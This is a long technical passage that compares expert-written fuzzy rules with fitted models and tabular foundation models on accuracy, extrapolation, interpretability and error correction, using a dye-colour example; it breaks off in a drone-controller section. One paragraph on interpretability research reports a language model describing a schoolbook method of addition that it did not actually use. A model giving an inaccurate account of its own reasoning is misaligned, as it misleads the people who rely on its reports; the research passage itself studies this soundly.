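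Most of FLARE's accuracy seems to come from its weights. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez generated rules at random and fitted only the weights, the model was still more accurate than all the published gradient-trained rule learners they tested. Using only the five largest contributions to each decision lowered macro-F1 by about three points. An accurate fuzzy classifier thus works a lot like a regression, adding up many small weighted effects, and such a model would be hard to write by hand.

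### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known, now sometimes predict better than boosted trees. They are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. They take the labelled examples of a new task as part of their input and predict the new cases without further training.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on loan data. TabPFN-3 predicted defaults better on 13 of 14 data sets and the size of the loss better on 6 of 7. The two exceptions were large, with about 308,000 and 59,000 cases. Medical data show a similar split. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). It scored lower on data from two large intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.792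 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

The broadest comparison is *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 142 data sets and 11 models. Tabular foundation models did significantly better than all the other models on half of the data sets, and at least one of them matched the best of the others on another fifth. They did worst on data sets with more than 100,000 training rows. Some of the researchers work for the company that develops TabPFN, but some of the weaknesses they found are in their own models.

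None of the 11 models was a fuzzy system. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, because it includes radial basis function networks, which are equivalent to Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy systems with Gaussian sets. The models had to learn mathematical functions of 100 inputs from 1,000 examples, and the networks had significantly larger errors than TabPFN on 28 of 29 functions. The number of inputs can't fully explain this, because another classical method, the Gaussian process, beat TabPFN on 14 functions and lost on 12.

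### Experts against algorithms in medicine and control

Developers of medical fuzzy systems often check only whether the system agrees with doctors. *Construction and validation of a preterm birth risk assessment model* reports a t-test on 153 selected cases, which found no significant difference between the model's ratings and those of obstetricians. This is weak evidence of agreement because a t-test compares averages. A model that rated half of the women too high and the other half too low by the same amount would also pass. *A Novel Fuzzy Expert System for the Identification of Severity*, on carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve problem in the wrist, cites a specialist's endorsement. Neither check shows whether a fitted model would have done better.

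Breast cancer research from 2001 and 2012, reviewed in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), came closer to a direct test by comparing a radiologist's rules with rules an algorithm had found in data. One of the algorithm's rules linked cancer to the density and volume of calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. The link was statistically significant, but the radiologist considered it risky to rely on without further evidence. The radiologist's own version of the rule also required an irregular shape.

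The radiologist's rules gave the same diagnosis as the radiologist in only 18 of 30 test cases. The other 12 diagnoses depended on features outside the 11 the rules could use. The test measured how much of the radiologist's judgement the rules captured, not which set of rules found more cancers.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), the rules had lower F1 scores than all the conventional learned models. However, language models wrote those rules, so the result may not apply to rules written by a cardiologist.

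Hand-written rules have a better record outside medicine. The steam engine's rules and the oil recovery system both outperformed weak alternatives, so neither result is a reason to expect hand-written rules to outperform a modern learned model that has plenty of data.

### When no rule fits the case

Experts can write rules only for situations they think of. In other situations, a fuzzy system's output depends largely on the shape of its sets.

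Triangular and trapezoidal membership functions fall to zero at their edges. If every rule has at least one condition with a degree of zero, all the firing strengths are zero and the weighted average becomes 0/0. The designer then has to provide a fallback, such as keeping a controller's last setting. In the FLARE experiments, several older rule learners chose the most common class when no rule fired. FLARE itself starts with a fixed number of points for each class, and these points decide the answer if no rule adds to them. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) arranges rules in a tree from general to specific, so the system can use the more general rule above if the specific rules hardly fire.

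A Gaussian curve never reaches zero, so the average always exists, even in the gap that the dyeing rules leave at medium concentrations. The table shows what happens as the concentration rises through this gap in a bath at 129 °C and 24 minutes. The calculation again uses the minimum for AND and the average of the centres. At this temperature, the rules that matter are rule 3 (a low concentration gives 12.8) and rule 5 (a high concentration gives 29.8). The last column gives the values on a straight line between these two conclusions.

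| Concentration (%) | Rule 3 fires at | Rule 5 fires at | Predicted K/S | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0002 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 2.00 | 0.236 | 0.015 | 13.7 | 18.0 |
| 3.38 | 0.009 | 0.176 | 28.5 | 22.2 |
| 5.86 | 0.0000002 | 1 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

As the concentration rises, the prediction hardly changes up to 2 per cent, more than doubles between 2 and 3.38 per cent, and then hardly changes again. Nothing in the chemistry suggests such a jump. It occurs where rule 5 starts to fire more strongly than rule 3, while both are firing weakly. Of the 120 samples of Blue 266, 24 had a concentration of 3 per cent, which is within this range, so the jump may explain part of the hand-written rules' error.

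A designer could fill the gap by interpolating between the nearest rules, as the straight line does. This gives a smoother answer, but it is right only if the colour deepens at a steady rate, which the expert never said. An extra rule for medium concentrations or a few measurements would be better.

### Outside the range of the data

None of the samples used a dye concentration above 6 per cent. For a 24-minute bath at 123 °C, the hand-written rules predict a K/S of 22.4 at a concentration of 5.86 per cent. At 10 per cent the prediction falls to 17.1, although more dye should not make the fabric paler.

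This happens because "high concentration" is a bell curve centred at 5.86 per cent, so 10 per cent counts as high only to degree 0.008. With the minimum for AND, all five rules that require a high concentration fire at this strength, however well or badly their other conditions fit, and the output is the plain average of their conclusions. With the product for AND, all five firing strengths shrink by the same factor and the prediction stays at 23.6. So the hand-written rules are not monotone either, at least with the minimum.

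The designer can easily prevent this mistake by keeping the highest set at degree 1 beyond its peak, which would keep the prediction at 22.4. FLARE's outermost sets have this shape, and FLARE treats any value outside the range of its training data as if it were at the nearest end. Tree ensembles behave similarly, because a bath at 150 °C passes the same tests as one at 130 °C and so gets the same prediction.

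Takagi-Sugeno rules with linear conclusions continue to apply their formulas instead. This works well if the process is linear, but badly if it levels off. In Babuška's linear example, the fitted slope is so close to the true one that the error grows by only one unit over a distance of 100. By contrast, the colour of Yellow 7 deepens up to about 110 °C, and further heat has no significant effect. A linear rule fitted only to data from cooler baths would predict that the colour keeps deepening above that temperature.

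A linear formula can also produce impossible answers. If a rule predicts a K/S of 10 at 100 °C and its formula rises by 0.7 per degree, it gives −4 at 80 °C, but K/S is a ratio of absorbed to scattered light and cannot be negative. The hand-written rules average fixed values, so their predictions always stay between 0 and 29.8, which is a possible range, though the predictions may still be wrong.

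### When conditions change

Even inputs within the familiar range can cause errors if they come from a new source or a later time. *Beyond IID* uses fraud detection to show how this affects testing. Someone investigating past fraud can test a model on random held-out transactions, but someone trying to stop new fraud has to test it on transactions later than those in its training data, because a random test would make some models look better than they are.

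*Beyond IID* covers both kinds of change. When the test cases came from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital or country, tabular foundation models lost their lead to well-tuned trees and neural networks. They also did worse on later cases, mostly because those data sets tended to be larger. The effect of time was not significant once the analysis accounted for size.

Other tests suggest that the newer models are not especially fragile. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 data sets. Most of the study's eight kinds of distortion lowered both scores, to 0.756 and 0.737 in the worst case, but TabPFN's average stayed higher under all eight. *TabPFN* (2025) found that the model could sometimes beat methods designed specifically to handle a shift in the inputs.

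Hand-written rules depend on the conditions the expert had in mind rather than on a training set. The dyeing study provides a small test of this because it reused the Blue 266 rules for other dyes. The error rose by 28 per cent for Brown 1, 13 per cent for Blue 56 and 38 per cent for Red 60. It is unknown whether a fitted model would have done better, because Nasiri and colleagues did not try the fitted Blue 266 rules on the other dyes. When samples of the new dye were available, however, refitting was clearly better, with an error of 2.25 for Brown 1 compared with 4.31 for the reused rules.

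### How many examples it takes to beat an expert

A short calculation shows why expert knowledge matters most when data are scarce. Suppose the expert's rules are typically wrong by an amount b, and that random measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ. Their mean squared error on new cases is

b² + σ²

and more data will not change it. Now take a formula with p parameters that least squares has fitted to n examples. If the formula is able to represent the true relationship, n is well above p, and the new cases resemble the old ones, its mean squared error is roughly

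σ² + σ²p/n.

The second term is the price of estimating the parameters from noisy data, and it shrinks as n grows. Fitting therefore beats the expert when

n > pσ²/b².

If the noise is 2 units of K/S and the expert is typically off by 1, a fitted model needs about four examples per parameter to beat the expert's rules. Fitting only the five colour values in those rules would take about 20 samples, a quadratic formula with ten parameters about 40, and the full Takagi-Sugeno system with 88 parameters about 350. If the expert is off by 2 instead of 1, these numbers fall to a quarter, since b is squared.

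The dyeing data are fairly consistent with this. In the later pattern-tree study by the same group, the quadratic formula for Blue 266 did worse than the hand-written rules with 20 training samples and matched them with 60. The expert's true advantage was probably smaller, because the people who wrote the rules had already seen the samples.

The Takagi-Sugeno rules fitted for Blue 266 had an error of only 1.28, despite having 74 fitted numbers and just 96 training samples, because the measurements had little noise. If the noise was no more than 1.28, the expert's error b must have been at least 3.1. Fitting therefore has an advantage when instruments are good, even with few samples.

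Public data sets show no simple threshold in size at which decision trees overtake fuzzy classifiers. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* compares four fuzzy classifiers with two kinds of ordinary decision tree and a method that learns non-fuzzy rules on ten data sets. On Appendicitis, with 106 patients, the best fuzzy classifier was right in 90.9 per cent of cases and the decision trees in 72.6 and 74.5 per cent. On Ring, with 7,400 cases, the trees reached 88.2 and 88.8 per cent and the best fuzzy classifier 84.4 per cent. But on Zoo, which has 101 animals, a tree reached 95.1 per cent and no fuzzy classifier got above 77.2 per cent. Most of the inputs in Zoo are yes-or-no features, such as whether the animal has feathers, and fuzzy sets give no advantage on these.

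The trend is clearer across larger collections. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ranked 20 models on all their data sets. FLARE's average rank was 4.8 on data sets with up to 1,000 rows and between 6.1 and 6.8 on larger ones. Logistic regression, which has a much more rigid form, dropped from 5.7 to worse than 8.8. A simple form does little harm until there are enough data to support a more complicated one.

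Tabular foundation models weaken the old argument that small data sets favour experts. Training on other tables teaches them what relationships generally look like, which partly replaces an expert's knowledge. In *Beyond IID* they were strongest on small data sets, including those with 100 to 1,000 training rows. The benchmark excluded anything smaller, so its results don't cover cases like 20 dyed samples.

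General expectations cannot replace knowledge of a specific process, though. An expert may know that more heat never makes this dye paler, and a builder can impose this on a fitted model. The breast cancer researchers used the similar principle that adding signs of cancer to a suspicious case should never make it look benign. They compared the algorithm's rules with a boundary that respects this principle and found a region where the rules would have called some cancers benign. The radiologist's rules had no such inconsistency.

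Experts can also know about cases that the data lack. For example, when a kiln's burning zone is extremely cold, operators cut the fuel instead of adding more. A well-run kiln rarely gets that cold, so even years of records may contain very few examples. A model fitted to those records could have a low average error and still add fuel when it should cut it.

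## Are fuzzy rules easier for people to understand?

A doctor or a plant operator may prefer a slightly less accurate system if they can understand how it works. Many defenders of fuzzy rules consider ease of understanding the rules' main advantage. But people use "understand" in several senses, and Lipton (2016) complains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often call a model interpretable without specifying which sense they mean.

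Some readers want to predict what a model will do. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Other readers only want to follow one decision, which can be much easier. Nobody can take in a decision tree with hundreds of branches at a glance, but any single case passes through only a few of its tests. Readers may also want to know what the parts of the model refer to. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

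The eight dyeing rules are easy to read but hard to simulate, because an exact prediction requires eight Gaussian curves, eight minimums and a weighted average. Someone who knows only the words can't tell whether 123 °C counts as medium or high. For a concentrated bath at that temperature, that person could predict anything from a medium colour (12.8) to a very high one (29.8), while the system calculates 22.4. A linear formula with three inputs is easier to simulate because it needs only three multiplications and three additions.

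The parts of a linear formula can mislead readers too. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune problems. He concludes that none of linear models, rules or decision trees are interpretable in themselves. A long list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

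Lipton also considers whether people understand the training algorithm. Researchers can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but they have no such proof for modern neural networks or for the genetic search that produces many fitted fuzzy rules. Hand-written rules need no training algorithm, but they come from an expert's thinking, which nobody can inspect.

### The case for fuzzy rules

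*Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, by Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, bases the case for fuzzy rules on a shared vocabulary. A person has a concept of "hot", and a fuzzy system has a curve with the same name. If the concept and the curve cover roughly the same temperatures, they are "cointensive", and the person can reason about the system in ordinary words.

They expect several benefits from this. Experts can compare learned rules with their own knowledge, combine the two, and change the system by adding a rule or moving a curve. They can also notice rules that conflict with common sense, which may be a sign of misleading data or overfitting. Users may have more confidence in a system when they can see how it reached an answer. This matters in medicine, where a doctor remains responsible for the decision.

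Hand-written rules also have the advantage that their author knows what they were meant to mean. If a colleague wonders whether "high temperature" includes 123 °C, the dyer who wrote the rule can answer. Hüllermeier, who is sceptical about most such claims, accepts that experts can understand the models they build themselves. Such a model stays close to what its author has in mind and usually has only a few inputs.

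Alonso and colleagues don't claim that every fuzzy system is readable. Until about 1990, researchers assumed fuzzy systems were readable because experts wrote most of the rules and used few variables. In the 1990s, researchers began fitting rules to data for accuracy, and the rules became much more complicated. Some then argued that fuzzy systems are readable only if they are designed carefully, and after 2000 researchers tried to work out what that requires.

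### Conditions for a readable rule base

Alonso and colleagues list the conditions that researchers have proposed. Each fuzzy set should fully contain at least one value, and its curve should have no sudden jumps and no dip in the middle. An input should have at most nine sets, and usually three to five, because people can hold only a few items in short-term memory. The sets should be clearly distinct and in their natural order, so that "medium" lies between "low" and "high". Every value should belong to at least one set to a reasonable degree, often 0.5.

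There should be few rules, each with few conditions. For every possible input, at least one rule should fire clearly, often with a strength of 0.5 or more, and that rule should account for most of the output. Some of these requirements conflict. For example, moving two fuzzy sets apart makes them more distinct but can open a gap between them.

*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) divides measures of readability into those that count parts and those that concern meaning. The table shows some of each for the hand-written dyeing rules.

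| Measure | Desired value | Dyeing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | few | 3 |
| Sets per input | at most 9 | 2 or 3 |
| Number of rules | few | 8 |
| Conditions in all rules together | few | 21 |
| Highest degree in any temperature set, at about 122 °C | at least 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Sum of the temperature degrees at 123 °C | about 1 | 0.47 |
| Strongest rule for the bath at 123 °C | at least 0.5 | 0.325 |
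| That rule's share of the output | most of it | 44 per cent |

The rules score well on all the count-based measures and badly on the measures of meaning. A temperature of 122 °C is barely medium and barely high, so the answer combines several weakly firing rules. The average number of rules that fire, another common measure, isn't informative here because with Gaussian curves all eight rules fire for every bath.

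According to Gacto and colleagues, most studies rely on the counts, and researchers have no widely accepted measure of meaning. One measure they propose compares the curves before and after an algorithm tunes them. It combines how far each curve moved, how much its width changed and how similar the areas under the two curves are. For Blue 266, the expert's curve for "high temperature" and the separately fitted curve of the same name share only about 7 per cent of their combined area.

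Interpretability scores may not match what people find readable. *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009) used a web poll and found opinions too diverse for a single numerical index. It recommends an index that adapts to the problem and the user. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built a tool that calculates several published criteria, and tested the criteria on users. Some criteria captured features that made rule bases significantly easier to interpret, but others mattered less than expected.

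### The "myth of interpretability"

Hüllermeier argues that fuzzy rules got their reputation for readability from small hand-written systems, and that large fitted ones don't deserve it. He thinks the fitted ones are no more interpretable than other types of model, and often less.

One reason is that a person may understand each rule but not the combined effect of a hundred of them. Many fitted systems also give each rule a weight and combine the results in complicated ways. FLARE, for example, adds up weighted contributions from about 270 rules. Hüllermeier notes that decision trees have the same problem, since accurate ones often have hundreds of nodes.

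Another reason is that the labels may not fit the curves. The algorithm shapes the curves to make good predictions, and a few outliers can change them. The narrow fitted set for "high temperature", for instance, leaves out most of what the dyer calls high. A user who sees only the words will misread every rule that contains the term. Showing the curves as well can prevent this, but the user then has to study a lot of technical detail.

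The rules may also change if the algorithm gets a slightly different sample of data. *Descriptive Stability of Fuzzy Rule Based Systems* (2021) treats the structure of a learned rule base as an explanation that researchers should assess separately from the rule base's accuracy. If two samples from the same process produce equally accurate but very different rules, neither set of rules is a reliable description of the process.

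Hüllermeier's argument is weaker when an algorithm has to keep the expert's sets and can choose only the rules, because the labels then keep their meaning. Having too many rules can still make the model hard to understand. He objects that researchers usually assume readability instead of demonstrating it, but he doesn't deny that fuzzy logic could help people build readable models.

### Do the labels do the explaining?

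Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, makes a more general argument about labels. He starts with a well-known diagram of cause and effect, in which the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The model would give the same results if someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings.

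For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Working out what an unlabelled part of the diagram stands for is the same kind of problem as working out what a unit in a neural network responds to. When the parts have labels, people may wrongly believe they have already solved this problem. He suggests that with unlabelled networks, it is at least obvious that we don't know what the parts mean.

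Commenters on the post raised several objections, one of which was that the number of parts matters. A model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000 for the same task. The difference between a trillion parameters and a quadrillion matters much less, because nobody could understand either model.

Another objection was that people choose the parts of a hand-built model and decide how to measure them. For example, they can take "season" from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Wentworth replied that variables in large hand-written programs also drift from what their names suggest, and that this causes many ordinary bugs. He added that people couldn't write a whole model by hand for the tasks deep learning solves, so a fair comparison has to involve learned structures on both sides.

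A third objection was that someone who builds a model as a diagram knows from the start how it calculates. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a large diagram, they would consider it great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Wentworth partly accepted this objection.

The dyeing rules are a simple test of the argument. Without labels, rule 5 becomes

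IF x₁ is A₃ AND x₃ is C₃ THEN y is E₅

and its predictions stay the same. Some of the meaning is still easy to recover. The three sets for x₁ have their centres at 100, 117 and 129, so a reader can call them low, medium and high again. The reader also knows that the output is a weighted average, so it can't go above the highest conclusion or below the lowest. The word "temperature" isn't recoverable from the rules, but the thermometer connected to x₁ settles what it refers to. The same thermometer could supply a neural network, so fuzzy rules have no special advantage there.

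Wentworth's argument therefore has little force against a small rule base whose inputs and outputs are all measured quantities, because anyone can check what "high" means by looking at its curve. It is much stronger against a system with intermediate quantities that nobody measures. Some fuzzy researchers have also taken up the issue. *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems* proposes judging a system by what its components mean in the real world.

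### Fitted rules for old ships

*Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) shows what can happen to such intermediate quantities. European law requires owners to recycle old ships at approved facilities, but many ships end up on beaches in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, where workers break them up in hazardous conditions. A Dutch inspectorate wants to predict which ships are nearing the end of their lives so that it can warn the owners in time. Its inspectors have to explain to a company why they chose it.

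The model has 15 inputs, including age, type, tonnage and engine power. A flat rule base with three sets per input would need more than 14 million rules. People familiar with the data therefore arranged the inputs into seven small rule bases, with intermediate quantities such as "length", "size" and "propulsion". A genetic algorithm then fitted 507 rules and the curves. Only seven rules, one from each rule base, are needed to describe any one prediction.

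For one ship that the model classified correctly, several of the labels make no sense. Its overall length, tonnage and carrying capacity in tonnes are all large, but the rules label its "length" and "size" as low. Three of the six intermediate quantities also change labels between the rule that produces them and the rule that uses them. "Carrying capacity", for example, changes from low to medium. This is probably because defuzzification turns each conclusion into a number, which may then best fit a different set in the next rule base.

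The genetic algorithm scored only the final predictions, so nothing in the training tied the word "low" to short ships. Suppose someone swaps "low" and "high" for the intermediate length, in both the rules that produce it and the rules that use it, and mirrors its curves. Every prediction stays the same, so the version with the sensible labels scores no better. Wentworth describes this same problem, and it arises here even though the model's designers made readability their main goal.

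The fuzzy model also made worse predictions than the inspectorate's random forest. The table is based on an assumed 500 ships a year, 50 of them near the end of their lives. Average precision measures how well a model ranks these ships above the others, and the best score is 1.

| Model | Ships flagged | Old ships found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36 | 29 | 0.77 |
| Decision tree with three levels | 33 | 17 | 0.40 |
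| Fuzzy rules | 280 | 40 | 0.33 |

The fuzzy model found the most old ships, but only by flagging more than half of all ships. Picking 280 ships at random would find about 28 old ones. The random forest could also find more if inspectors lowered its threshold, and its higher average precision suggests that finding 40 would take far fewer than 280 inspections.

The fuzzy model's behaviour also depended heavily on the training sample. The researchers trained each type of model five times on different parts of the data. In one run, propulsion type affected the fuzzy model's predictions much as it affected those of the tree and the forest, but in another run this pattern disappeared. The tree and the forest were more consistent across runs.

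The researchers didn't test whether inspectors understood the rules, but they expected seven rules to be too complex for non-technical users. Earlier work at the inspectorate had found that users tend to prefer simple text with simplified charts.

### Experiments with readers

Tests of other readable models give a better idea of what people can do with them. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility...* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues asked business students questions about classification models presented as decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of written rules. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, and most of them preferred the tables. So a list of IF-THEN sentences may not be the best way to present a rule-based model. A fuzzy rule base with two inputs also fits into a table, with one cell for each combination of sets.

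*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage and colleagues, 2019) varied the complexity of rule sets. Online participants had to work out the model's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change in the input would change the answer. Longer rule sets slowed participants down. Defining new terms and using them as conditions in the rules slowed them down even more, while repeating the same condition in several rules had little effect. This suggests a drawback of splitting a fuzzy rule base into a tree, since every split introduces a new term, but the tree may still be easier to read than the large flat rule base it replaces.

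In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how people use a model when they can see how it works. About 3,800 people took part in a series of experiments, mostly on predicting New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its predictions.

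Participants who saw the formula with two features predicted the model's output better, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. People who can predict a model's output may therefore still fail to notice when it is wrong.

None of these three experiments used fuzzy rules. Fuzzy rules could do better because their terms are more familiar than numerical thresholds, or worse because several rules contribute to each answer. In a fair test, people would predict the outputs and find the mistakes of fuzzy rules, ordinary rules and a learned model, all with similar accuracy.

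### Explaining learned models

People who can't read a model can ask for an explanation of its outputs instead. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the inputs. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way for fuzzy rules, tree ensembles and neural networks.

Suppose a dyer wants to know why the hand-written rules predict a K/S of 22.4 for a bath at 123 °C and 5.86 per cent. The comparison is a bath at 117 °C and 0.30 per cent, for which they predict 0.8. Both baths last 24 minutes. The effect of each input depends on which one changes first:

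| Order of changes | Effect of temperature | Effect of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Concentration first | 6.1 | 15.5 |
| Average | 8.6 | 13.0 |

The averages are the inputs' contributions, and they add up to the difference of 21.6. But the single figure for temperature doesn't show that heat has a much larger effect with little dye than with a lot. The result also depends on the comparison bath. SHAP normally compares a case with many examples instead of one. With 15 inputs, an exact calculation has to consider 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of changed and unchanged inputs, so practical versions use sampling or the model's structure to reduce the work.

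The shipbreaking researchers used SHAP to shorten their rules. For the ship described above, leaving out unimportant inputs reduced the seven rules to four, which covered 97 per cent of the total contributions. Two rules covered 85 per cent. These percentages don't measure how often the short rules agree with the model. The shorter version contains a final rule about length and engine power, whereas the model's final rules use size and propulsion, so an inspector would be reading a rule that isn't in the model.

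Lipton warns that explanations made after the fact can be convincing but misleading. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, but moving a single pixel can change the highlighting a lot. Other systems train a second model to produce explanations like those people would give, but these may have little to do with how the first model works. Lipton compares this to admissions officers who justify decisions by citing leadership or originality when the real reason is racial or gender bias.

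Researchers who study the inside of neural networks try to avoid this problem. A single unit in a large network often responds to many unrelated things, so they train a second model that describes the activity of many units as a combination of a few "features". They label a feature based on the texts that activate it, then test the label by changing the feature and observing what happens.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach to one of the company's language models. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features related to Texas. Replacing these with features related to California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The researchers checked that the features did what their labels suggested, so these labels have better evidence behind them than those of most fitted fuzzy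 sets.

The researchers also found a clear case of a misleading explanation. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. But the researchers' method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only part of what the model did.

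Developers can also train a network to be easier to read, for instance by forcing most of its connection weights to be zero. According to a comment on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing at useful levels of sparsity. That would be impractical for the largest language models, but often feasible for a small industrial model.

A small model may not need such methods. The dyeing task has only three inputs, so a few graphs can show how the predicted colour changes with temperature at different concentrations and times. A dyer can read these graphs without knowing whether a neural network or a fuzzy system produced them. The graphs often give a better idea of the model's output than the weights or the rules do, though they don't show how the model calculates it.

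### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that explaining an unreadable model is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would reproduce the original model exactly, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong for 10 per cent of cases, the user doesn't know which ones.

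Rudin also rejects the common view that readable models have to be less accurate. She argues that when data come in tables with meaningful columns, many different models often have about the same accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple. In her best-known example, an algorithm produced a list of three rules that use age, sex and the number of previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that draws on more than 130 factors.

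The evidence on the accuracy of readable models is mixed. In the tests of FLARE, a sum of learned curves scored within about one point of the best boosted trees on one large collection of data sets, and people can plot and inspect each curve. On the shipping data, both readable models did much worse than the random forest. This is a weak counterexample, because the researchers limited the decision tree to three levels and didn't try a sum of curves. But tabular foundation models, which appeared after Rudin's paper, have made the best accuracy harder to match, especially on small data sets.

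Lipton had raised a different objection three years earlier. A transparent model may help win doctors' trust, but insisting on transparency could do harm if a less transparent model would save more patients. He wanted people to check that a demand for transparency is justified and not just a prejudice against new methods. The apartment experiments also count against the assumption that people supervise a model better when they can see how it works. Rudin's argument about faithfulness still holds despite both objections, because a readable model at least lets an expert check the real reason for a decision.

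Her argument supports readable models in general, not hand-written or fuzzy ones in particular. An algorithm found the three rules about rearrest, and their conditions have sharp limits. Anyone who knows a defendant's age and record can apply the rules and get the same answer as the computer. If the rules used fuzzy terms such as "young" and "many previous offences", the defendant's lawyer would also need the curves that define those terms and the method of combining the rules to check the result.

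## How are errors found and corrected in each?

When a model gives a wrong answer, someone has to find the part that caused it, change that part, and check that other answers haven't got worse. Fuzzy rules mainly help with finding the cause.

### Tracing a wrong answer through the rules

Suppose a dyer measures a K/S of 22 for a bath at 129 °C, 24 minutes and a concentration of 3.38 per cent. (The measurement is invented.) The eight hand-written rules predict 28.5. The designer could go about it like this:

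1. List the firing strengths. Rule 5, for a high temperature and a high concentration, fires at 0.176. No other rule gets above 0.01.
2. Look for the cause. If a rule fires strongly where it should, its conclusion may be wrong. If it fires strongly where it shouldn't, one of its sets may be too wide. Here every rule fires weakly, because the expert wrote no rule for a medium concentration.
3. Plot the output over a range of inputs to see how far the error extends.
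4. Make one change, then run the earlier cases again.

Software can help designers find and correct errors in fuzzy systems. MathWorks' *Analyze Fuzzy System Using Fuzzy Logic Designer* describes one view that shows how every rule responds to a chosen input, another that plots the output as a surface over two inputs, and a third that shows how far the output is from measured data. Where the errors are large, MathWorks advises adding or changing rules in a hand-built system and suggests that a system tuned by an algorithm may need more training data. For rule bases arranged in a tree, the software also displays intermediate results, so the designer can find the stage where a value first goes wrong.

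A surface plot shows how the output changes with only two inputs while the others are held fixed. A system with ten inputs has 45 pairs to plot, and each plot depends on the values chosen for the other eight inputs.

### How far an edit reaches

The designer could repair the dyeing error by adding a ninth rule: if the temperature is high and the concentration is medium, then K/S is high. The designer could instead narrow the set "high concentration" from a width of 1.33 to 0.88, so that rule 5 fires less at 3.38 per cent. The table shows the effect of each repair on five 24-minute baths.

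| Bath | Original prediction | With the new rule | With the narrower set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 °C, 3.38% (the error) | 28.5 | 20.8 | 22.0 |
| 129 °C, 2.00% | 13.7 | 16.7 | 12.7 |
| 129 °C, 5.86% | 29.8 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| 117 °C, 3.38% | 15.0 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| 123 °C, 5.86% | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

The narrower set matches the dyer's measurement exactly, but it is a worse repair than the new rule. Five of the eight rules use "high concentration", so the narrower set also lowers the prediction at 117 °C, which nobody had questioned. It does not fill the real gap either. The new rule hardly affects the other baths, except the one at 2 per cent, which lies in the same gap.

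A short formula shows why adding a rule has mostly local effects. If the existing firing strengths add up to W and the output is y, a new rule with firing strength w and conclusion z changes the output by

w / (W + w) × (z − y).

For the bath with the error, the new rule fires at 1 and the other rules' firing strengths add up to 0.19, so the new rule gets 84 per cent of the weight. At 117 °C it gets less than 2 per cent. With triangular sets, the new rule would not fire outside its block of inputs, so the edit would change nothing there. With Gaussian sets, a distant rule that fires at 0.01 can still noticeably affect the output in a gap where all the other rules fire just as weakly.

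Overlap between fuzzy sets spreads the effects of an edit, but designers can't solve this by removing the overlap, because it also makes the output change gradually. Vo and Detyniecki point out in *Towards Smooth Monotonicity in Fuzzy Inference System* that the output of a Mamdani system stays flat wherever only one rule fires.

### A take-off controller

Rules can look right one by one and still work badly together. Henry, Tsai and Cohen (2026), in *Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances*, present a controller that is meant to keep a drone away from aircraft and birds during take-off. Calculating the best path takes 2 to 3 seconds, so the controller uses fuzzy rules to decide when an obstacle makes a new calculation worthwhile. It has 25 hand-written rules in three stages:

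- Four rules use an obstacle's type and size to set the radius of the zone the drone should avoid.
- Twelve rules use its distance and closing speed to rate the urgency.
- Nine rules combine the radius and the urgency into an activation value, which determines whether to recalculate the path.

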